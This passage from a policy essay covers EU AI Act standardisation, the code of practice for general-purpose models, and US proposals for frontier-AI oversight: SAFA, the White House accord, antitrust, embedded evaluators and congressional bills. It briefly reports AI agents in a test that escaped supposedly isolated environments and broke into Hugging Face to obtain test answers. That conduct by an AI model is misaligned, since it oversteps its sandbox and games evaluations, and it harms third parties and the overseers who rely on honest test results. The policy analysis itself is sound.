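Providers fairly complained that without standards they would have to guess what "acceptable" risk meant, with large fines if they guessed wrong. Small firms would have found this hardest. But the Act's duties do not legally depend on the standards, and by postponing the duties because the standards were late, legislators gave companies on the committee a reason to take their time. They limited the damage by setting fixed dates. In November 2025 the Commission had proposed to start the duties after it confirmed that standards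 or other guidance were ready, with the same two dates as the latest possible. Under that plan, a slow committee could have delayed the duties, but only until those dates.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected big technology companies of deliberately slowing JTC 21 down to keep the work at ISO. Nobody has shown this, and there are more ordinary explanations. The committee began work on the request before legislators had finished the Act, the subject had few established methods, and dozens of national bodies had to agree. Simcoe's research on internet standards found that commercial conflict lengthens negotiations considerably, which can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that lost the argument about ISO/IEC 42001 still benefited from the time it took.

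Companies may gain more than sixteen months. A high-risk system on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though the rules are stricter for systems that public authorities use. A company could start selling recruitment software in November 2027 and keep selling the same model for years without meeting the high-risk duties.

No data yet exist on whether the EU's AI standards reduce harm, because the duties that EN 18286 supports do not apply until the end of 2027. Even then, researchers would have to allow for a selection effect and would need an AI equivalent of the American inventory of toxic releases.

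### Whether engineers can settle questions of rights

Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as the flammability of toys. The AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights, as Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris have observed.

Recruitment software illustrates the difficulty. Suppose that 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and that 50 of the men and 20 of the women have the required qualification. The software selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are identical for men and women. It selects 45 men, of whom 40 are qualified, and 24 women, of whom 16 are qualified. A man is thus almost twice as likely to be selected, but a third of the selected women are unqualified, compared with a ninth of the selected men.

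An engineer can measure all of these differences but cannot remove them all at once while the software makes mistakes and the two groups differ in qualifications. Someone has to decide which matters most, and that is a legal and political choice. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) recommends that EU law list subjects on which legislation may not rely on standards, including the definition of ethical values and fundamental rights. Giorgi also does not think private organisations should decide about rights, though she sees some advantage in leaving technical details to standards, because a law containing every detail would be even more complex.

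More seats for civil society would not fully solve this. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued during negotiations on the Act that wider participation would add viewpoints but was unlikely to supply the legal and political guidance the committee needs. Civil society members of JTC 21 have no more authority than industry members to decide how much discrimination the law permits.

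The committee can avoid the choice by writing a standard about procedure. The standard might require the provider to choose a measure of fairness, justify it and test the software against it. Hallensleben acknowledged that standards bodies tend to concentrate on processes, and that this makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. Shrishak objects that a company can then meet every requirement while the harm continues. Such a standard also leaves the decision to the provider, which has the most to gain from choosing a measure that suits it.

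Under the Commission's checklist, a harmonised standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, include reproducible tests, and avoid interpreting the law. It is hard to see how a standard on bias could meet all these conditions, because setting a numerical limit would mean interpreting the Act's vague wording, and omitting one would leave the provider with an arbitrary choice.

The Commission answers that it checks every standard before citing it, and that more fundamental rights experts take part in JTC 21 than in any comparable work on product safety. A woman whom the software unfairly rejects can also still sue under discrimination law, because the presumption of conformity covers only the AI Act. But she would first have to find out that software had rejected her and why, and the high-risk rules were partly meant to prevent the harm before anyone had to sue.

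As an alternative, Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, which give the same presumption of conformity. It may do so if the standards are late, for example, or do not deal adequately with fundamental rights. An elected parliament can question the Commission, and companies and citizens know whom to blame for a bad specification. Companies lobby the Commission too, so its specifications would not be free of industry influence, and it would still need technical help. Public authorship also does not guarantee quality, as the American government's cigarette test showed.

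In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans for the time being to write common specifications, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. This puts less pressure on JTC 21. The furniture industry accepted a strict dresser standard when the government had a finished rule ready to replace it, but the Commission has no such replacement ready. The Commission could limit its specifications to the few questions of rights that the committee is badly placed to answer, such as which differences between groups a recruitment system must keep within limits, and leave testing methods to the engineers. Cheit recommended a similar division of labour for American regulators.

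### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU produced a code of practice for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, without waiting for standards bodies. The Act called for the code, and the Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. Independent chairs and vice-chairs, mostly academics, wrote it. They included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Nuria Oliver and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 submissions. The first draft appeared in November 2024 and the final code in July 2025. Providers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance until harmonised standards are available, but they do not get the presumption of conformity that comes with a standard.

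Corporate Europe Observatory considered this process at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21. The companies that make the models had dedicated workshops with the chairs, which other participants could not attend. The Observatory expected these companies to do most of the work and predicted that the result would be a non-binding checklist. Its complaint about access is fair, because a private conversation with the person drafting the text is valuable, and outsiders cannot answer arguments they do not hear. In a JTC 21 working group, a trade unionist can at least hear Microsoft's argument and reply to it.

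In other respects the code's drafting was more open. The public knew who the chairs were and could read each draft as it appeared, whereas JTC 21's members are officially anonymous and its working documents are confidential until the public enquiry. The chairs did not work for the companies they were writing about. They also finished in less than a year, partly because they did not need national committees to agree or participants to hold a formal vote.

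Rights advocates lost some ground during the drafting of the code. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks, the dangers that the most capable models could pose to society as a whole. The final code requires every signatory to assess the risks of weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, but lists discrimination only among the other risks that a provider should consider. Company lobbying may have contributed to the change, but there was also a reasonable argument that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model, and that the high-risk rules cover uses such as choosing between job applicants. That argument is less reassuring now that those rules have been postponed.

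The code also lets signatories set their own criteria for how much risk is acceptable, provided that they justify them, which leaves them much the same discretion as a procedural standard would. The main difference so far is that the Commission has begun to check on providers. It gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests asked about model safety, security and independent evaluations, and reportedly went to developers of some of the world's most advanced models. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission can fine a company that gives misleading answers, and if the answers are insufficient, it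 can evaluate the model itself.

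## The proposed standards body for frontier AI in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since been planning one themselves, without the government supervision he had in mind. The planned body has no safety record yet, so anyone judging it has to rely on its design, its founders' interests and the outside assessments that AI companies already allow.

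### The plan of July 2026

Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, suggests a federally overseen body modelled on FINRA. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would have to hire leading researchers and pay for large amounts of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis does not say that they would outnumber industry members, as outsiders must on FINRA's board.

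The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of a model's abilities, and set a threshold score. Any model above the threshold would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer lets others download it. The developer would submit the model for review up to 30 days before release. Testers would check whether it could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and would look for deception or attempts to bypass its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

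At first the body would write its tests in consultation with the companies. Later it would build its own "held-out" tests, which developers could not see in advance. A developer who knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it safer, much as cigarette makers designed filters to suit a testing machine whose puff they knew. Hassabis also proposes replacing outdated tests regularly, perhaps every quarter at first. Because the held-out tests would come later, the companies would have the most influence over the tests at the start, when the body was deciding what counts as a safe result.

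Participation would be voluntary at first. Once the review had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass it before anyone could deploy it in the American market. Hassabis does not say who would decide when the review had met that standard. Making the review mandatory would probably require an act of Congress, since a private body cannot keep non-members out of the market. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the situation became serious enough. Few standards bodies have had this power, and it raises the plan's hardest legal problem.

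Models below the threshold, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

A review before release cannot prevent harm that a model does while its developer is still testing it. In July 2026 OpenAI tested an unreleased model on its ability to exploit software flaws. According to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, an opinion article, AI agents in the test communicated through a software repository shared by their supposedly isolated environments. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they expected to find some of the test's answers. A review in the last 30 days before release would have come too late to prevent the break-in. Nguyen and colleagues want the agreement that commits companies to funding to also guarantee several years of access to their internal models, so that companies cannot quietly withdraw either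 one.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, would give the government a larger role. In a September essay quoted in the same article, he called regulating every American frontier company the most effective way to slow development, because regulation also binds companies that refuse to co-operate. He also wanted outside evaluators permanently embedded in the companies. Hassabis would have a private body write the rules under federal supervision and give them legal force later, while Amodei would prefer the rules to come from the government, with companies taking voluntary steps until it acts. The two men do not treat these plans as rivals, and Hassabis publicly endorsed the direction of Amodei's essay and linked it to his own proposal.

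### How the federal part fell away

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The proposal was not adopted that summer. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes the delay to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government became involved.

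The government was also short of people to do the supervising. The director of the Commerce Department's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), resigned in July after three months in the job, leaving the centre without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

The companies have confirmed fairly little. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body and that the idea came from Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the talks had apparently begun before Amodei's essay of 12 September.

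Nearly everything more specific comes from unnamed people quoted in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They gave the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and said the companies hoped to launch it without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The three companies did not immediately answer questions about the report, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*. As of early December, there was no sign that any of them had announced a launch. Some news aggregators describe SAFA as already operating, apparently mistaking the plan for a launch.

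SAFA would reportedly write guidelines for reporting safety incidents, set qualifications for auditors and support outside organisations that test models before release. It would also define what the companies' existing voluntary promises mean in practice. This could be valuable because it is hard to show that a company has broken a promise to test a model "thoroughly" if nobody has defined the word. The working group had not decided who could join or whether SAFA should run its own tests. Some members thought it should, because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to examine frontier models properly.

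Reported candidates to lead it include former officials from both parties, such as Sriram Krishnan, a Trump adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, Joe Biden's science adviser. For scientific advice, the group considered Beth Barnes, who runs METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The group had reportedly not yet approached everyone on the list. Both scientists are well qualified, but METR might need SAFA's approval as an auditor, and SAFA would assess OpenAI. Very few people can test frontier models well, and most of them have ties to the companies, the existing evaluators or both.

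SAFA is reportedly modelled on FINRA, but it would lack FINRA's compulsory membership and federal supervision. Nobody has set out what SAFA could do to a member that ignored it. Some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later. Until then, a company that disliked a SAFA standard could presumably leave.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

The same companies already have an industry body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical guidance, supports safety research and helps its members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. It does not license models or punish members. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about a risk by setting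 up a new organisation, which may not solve the problem.

On 29 September 2026, five days after the report about SAFA, President Donald Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

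1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do during training and deployment, and that keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord covers training as well as release, so on paper it would have applied to the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It also includes Meta and Nvidia, whose chief executives had opposed an industry-wide approach. But it has no penalties, and Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that nobody can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and other technology companies attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

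Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not create a common auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore write its own controls and choose the auditor who checks them, an arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. If a company's rules gave staff 30 days to investigate a model that had entered another firm's computers, an auditor could correctly confirm that the staff always met the deadline, even though 30 days would be much too slow. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop common standards, which might eventually limit this freedom.

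On 3 December the White House announced dates for putting the accord into practice. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for the board committee to meet by the same date. The auditors may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are ready. That could be useful if they help make the standards stricter, but an auditor who helps write a company's rules is less likely to criticise them later.

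Supporters of the accord reacted to it differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord's text states that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law over time.

### The charge that the companies are forming a cartel

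Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American companies in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and whose interests they would protect. *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026) reports his view that solutions should come from governments and the public, in consultation with industry. Cohere is a much smaller competitor of these companies, so Gomez has a commercial interest in the outcome. Hydrolevel and Carlon also had a commercial interest when they complained about the boiler and electrical codes, and they were largely right.

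Sacks had similarly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. His enthusiasm for the accord is consistent with this if he mainly worries about barriers to new companies, since a page of voluntary principles creates almost none. But the accord does nothing to stop established companies from writing lenient rules for themselves.

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have a more specific reason to worry. Tom's Hardware's *AI leaders clash over safety fears* describes the dispute about slowing down as partly a conflict between them and companies that keep their models closed. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would work with the standards body to fix critical vulnerabilities after release. OpenAI can correct a model on its own servers within hours, but the developer of an open model cannot recall the copies people have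 downloaded. A standard that demanded quick corrections would address a real danger but also shut out the closed companies' cheapest competitors. The steel industry's argument about burning plastic conduit likewise raised a real danger while serving the industry's interest in excluding a competitor.

SAFA's founders are three companies whose best models are closed. Meta and many open-model developers are reportedly not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. They would then face rules they had not helped to write. The seats for open-source representatives on Hassabis's board would help with this.

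### What a compulsory test would cost

Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because a model is expensive to train but relatively cheap to supply to one more customer. A compulsory test adds another fixed cost, which gives economists a further reason for concern.

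Nobody has published a price for testing a model, so this illustration assumes that each release requires a $20 million test. Anthropic had about $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune's report on its securities filing. A company with that revenue would take in the price of the test in less than three hours. A company with $50 million in annual revenue would need nearly five months. If the smaller company released two models a year, it would have $10 million of revenue left for everything else.

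Hassabis's exemption is meant to prevent this, and for most small companies it would. But a company with $50 million in revenue could hardly train a frontier model from scratch without a lot of investors' money. If we assume it raised $1 billion for the training, the test would add only 2% to the cost. Comparing the test's cost with revenue therefore overstates the burden on a well-funded newcomer.

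The exemption would help a small company much less if it improved an open model that was already close to the threshold. The company might then have to pay $20 million to test a model it had spent $1 million adapting. If the threshold rose with the best models, last year's frontier models would become exempt even though they could still help someone make a weapon. If it stayed fixed, falling costs would bring more small developers under the rule.

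California's SB 53, a 2025 law, instead applies its heaviest duties only to developers that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The company in the example would be exempt from these duties no matter how capable its model was. A revenue threshold protects small companies more reliably, while a capability threshold is better at covering dangerous models.

The standards body could avoid most of this problem by charging its members in proportion to revenue, as FINRA largely does. Suppose it ran ten tests a year at $20 million each and its members had combined revenue of $150 billion. The company with $50 million in revenue would owe about $67,000 a year. The large companies would pay nearly all the costs, which would address the complaint about small competitors but might strengthen the complaint about influence.

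### The companies' defence

The companies' defenders can reply that the companies are asking for binding law, which would limit their freedom too. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would write recent and pending state laws into federal law and then prevent the states from making their own. It would also strengthen CAISI. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of both companies again called for tighter rules and pointed out that they had recently paused the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards.

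Asking for regulation does not prove good intentions, since it can be a way of raising rivals' costs. OpenAI's blueprint would also spare the company from following many different state laws. The pauses are better evidence of good intentions, because a company that holds back its own model loses sales immediately and gains a competitive advantage only if its rivals have to wait too.

Recent incidents are the strongest part of the defence. OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems, so they had not made up the danger to keep Cohere out. But the incidents justify some kind of rule, not necessarily one written by the three largest developers. Nguyen and colleagues would let industry money pay for shared testing equipment, but not for any of the work of defining "safe" and "tested". They compare companies that fund their own evaluators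 with the banks that paid for the credit ratings of their own securities before the 2008 crisis.

That separation is attractive, though the proposal does not specify a source for the neutral money. It may also be stricter than necessary. Pooled industry money, like the central fund that paid Gujarat's auditors, might work well enough for AI if no company could choose its assessor or withhold its share after a bad result.

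### Safety agreements and antitrust law

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI would face the least legal risk if it published methods for testing models or guidelines for reporting incidents. The risk would be greater if its members jointly refused to deal with companies that failed its tests, and greatest if they agreed to slow AI development.

Competitors who agree to delay their products limit what customers can buy. AI companies that did this would argue that competition pushes each of them to release models before they are safe. In 1978 the Supreme Court heard a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society said that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether competition itself was bad for safety and left that question to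 Congress. An agreement to slow AI development differs from a ban on price bidding, but the companies would have to explain why the same reasoning should not apply.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* describes a proposed class action already filed by four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They allege that the companies agreed to slow development and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. They say the co-ordination dates from July 2026, when the leading companies signed a statement about the competitive pressure that discourages any one company from slowing down alone. The plaintiffs accept that development should slow for safety's sake, but object to private companies arranging it among themselves.

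They will have to prove that an agreement exists. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support, but executives can publicly favour the same idea without agreeing to act on it. An organisation with the power to co-ordinate a slowdown would make an agreement much easier to prove.

Amodei acknowledged the legal risk in his essay and hoped the government would grant an exemption. Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one before starting. Both can be right, because the companies can write tests together without an exemption but would probably need one to slow down jointly. Gomez sees the request itself as a warning sign. An exemption limited to sharing test results and reporting incidents would be fairly easy to defend. One that covered release dates would give the companies a legal way to protect each other from competition,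 and a public official would have to decide when a pause began and ended.

The 2004 law that reduces antitrust damages for standards bodies offers limited help, because a group of three companies might not qualify as a standards body and the law does not cover the companies themselves. The companies are much safer from antitrust liability if they ask Congress to impose a slowdown, because the *Noerr* doctrine protects joint lobbying.

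### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside checking has begun without a standards body. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff had access much like that of its employees. The company compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

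OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. There are good reasons for both powers, since a report might explain how to misuse a model or expose a flaw before engineers have fixed it. But even a few weeks' delay could hold back a critical report until after OpenAI had released the model concerned.

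The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence in one important way. A bank examiner works for the government, and the bank cannot ask the examiner to leave, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. However, METR says it takes no money from AI companies, so it lacks the financial reason to please them that Gujarat's auditors had.

METR's first major report under public scrutiny suggests that its staff are willing to criticise their host, Anthropic. On 20 October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Misaligned models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's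 report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

The review is more useful than a certificate would have been. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic might assume that the safeguards worked, when the agreement rested on a limit that each new model could remove. Examples redacted from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could report that conclusion, but outsiders cannot examine the evidence for it.

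Neither METR nor any other embedded assessor can stop a release, but they can tell the company, and usually the public, that something is wrong. Whether a warning is enough depends on how much the company, its customers or the government cares, as it did for INPO's inspectors at Peach Bottom.

### Who writes the rule, who pays and who can refuse

As of early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Unlike OpenAI's blueprint, none of them would override stronger state laws.

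The proposals differ in how early and how firmly the government would act. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so its regulator would have to judge danger without them. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally caused to others. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time in an industry that releases new models every few months.

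*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the American advocacy group ARI, would also have a federal regulator write the standards, drawing on industry practice and independent research. The standards could become stricter but never looser. This would protect the public from later lobbying, but it would also preserve any requirement that turned out to be useless. The government could act in an emergency that the standards did not cover, and a court would promptly review its actions.

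State laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, but the state can fine one that promises an outside assessment in its framework and fails to carry it out. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, with fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. These fines are small for a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue and matter mainly because of the publicity they bring.

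National rules are limited because a dangerous model can come from another country. In September 2026, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI. Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed one way to do this in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organisation would certify countries rather than companies, by checking whether each government enforced agreed standards on its own developers. Other countries could refuse to sell an uncertified country the chips needed for training, or to import products that relied on its AI. Aviation already has a similar system, in which an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

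| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who pays | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's plan | A private body under federal oversight, at first in consultation with the companies | Mostly industry | Nobody at first; later the body, for the American market |
| SAFA, as reported | The authority, without federal oversight | Presumably its members | Not settled |
| White House accord | Each company, with some joint standards | Each company | The company itself |
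| Bills in Congress | Mainly a federal regulator; no binding standards under the FRONTIER Act | Probably taxpayers | The regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Each company, in a framework it must publish | Each company | The company itself, though the state can fine it |
| Trager's proposal | An international organisation | Probably governments | National regulators, under pressure from trade restrictions |

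Trager's proposal would give a government a strong reason to regulate its own companies, but only if the countries that buy AI products and make the chips took part. China's position makes this difficult. Its state media have dismissed the American companies' plans as a club that wrote its rules before saying who could join. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that American allies such as the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and suggest reserving seats for allied governments from the start.

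The American government has already blocked models without any of these laws. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary system in which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in all but name. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the system works. Officials can therefore block a release without companies knowing in advance which test a model has to pass, or the public knowing whether the test concerns safety.
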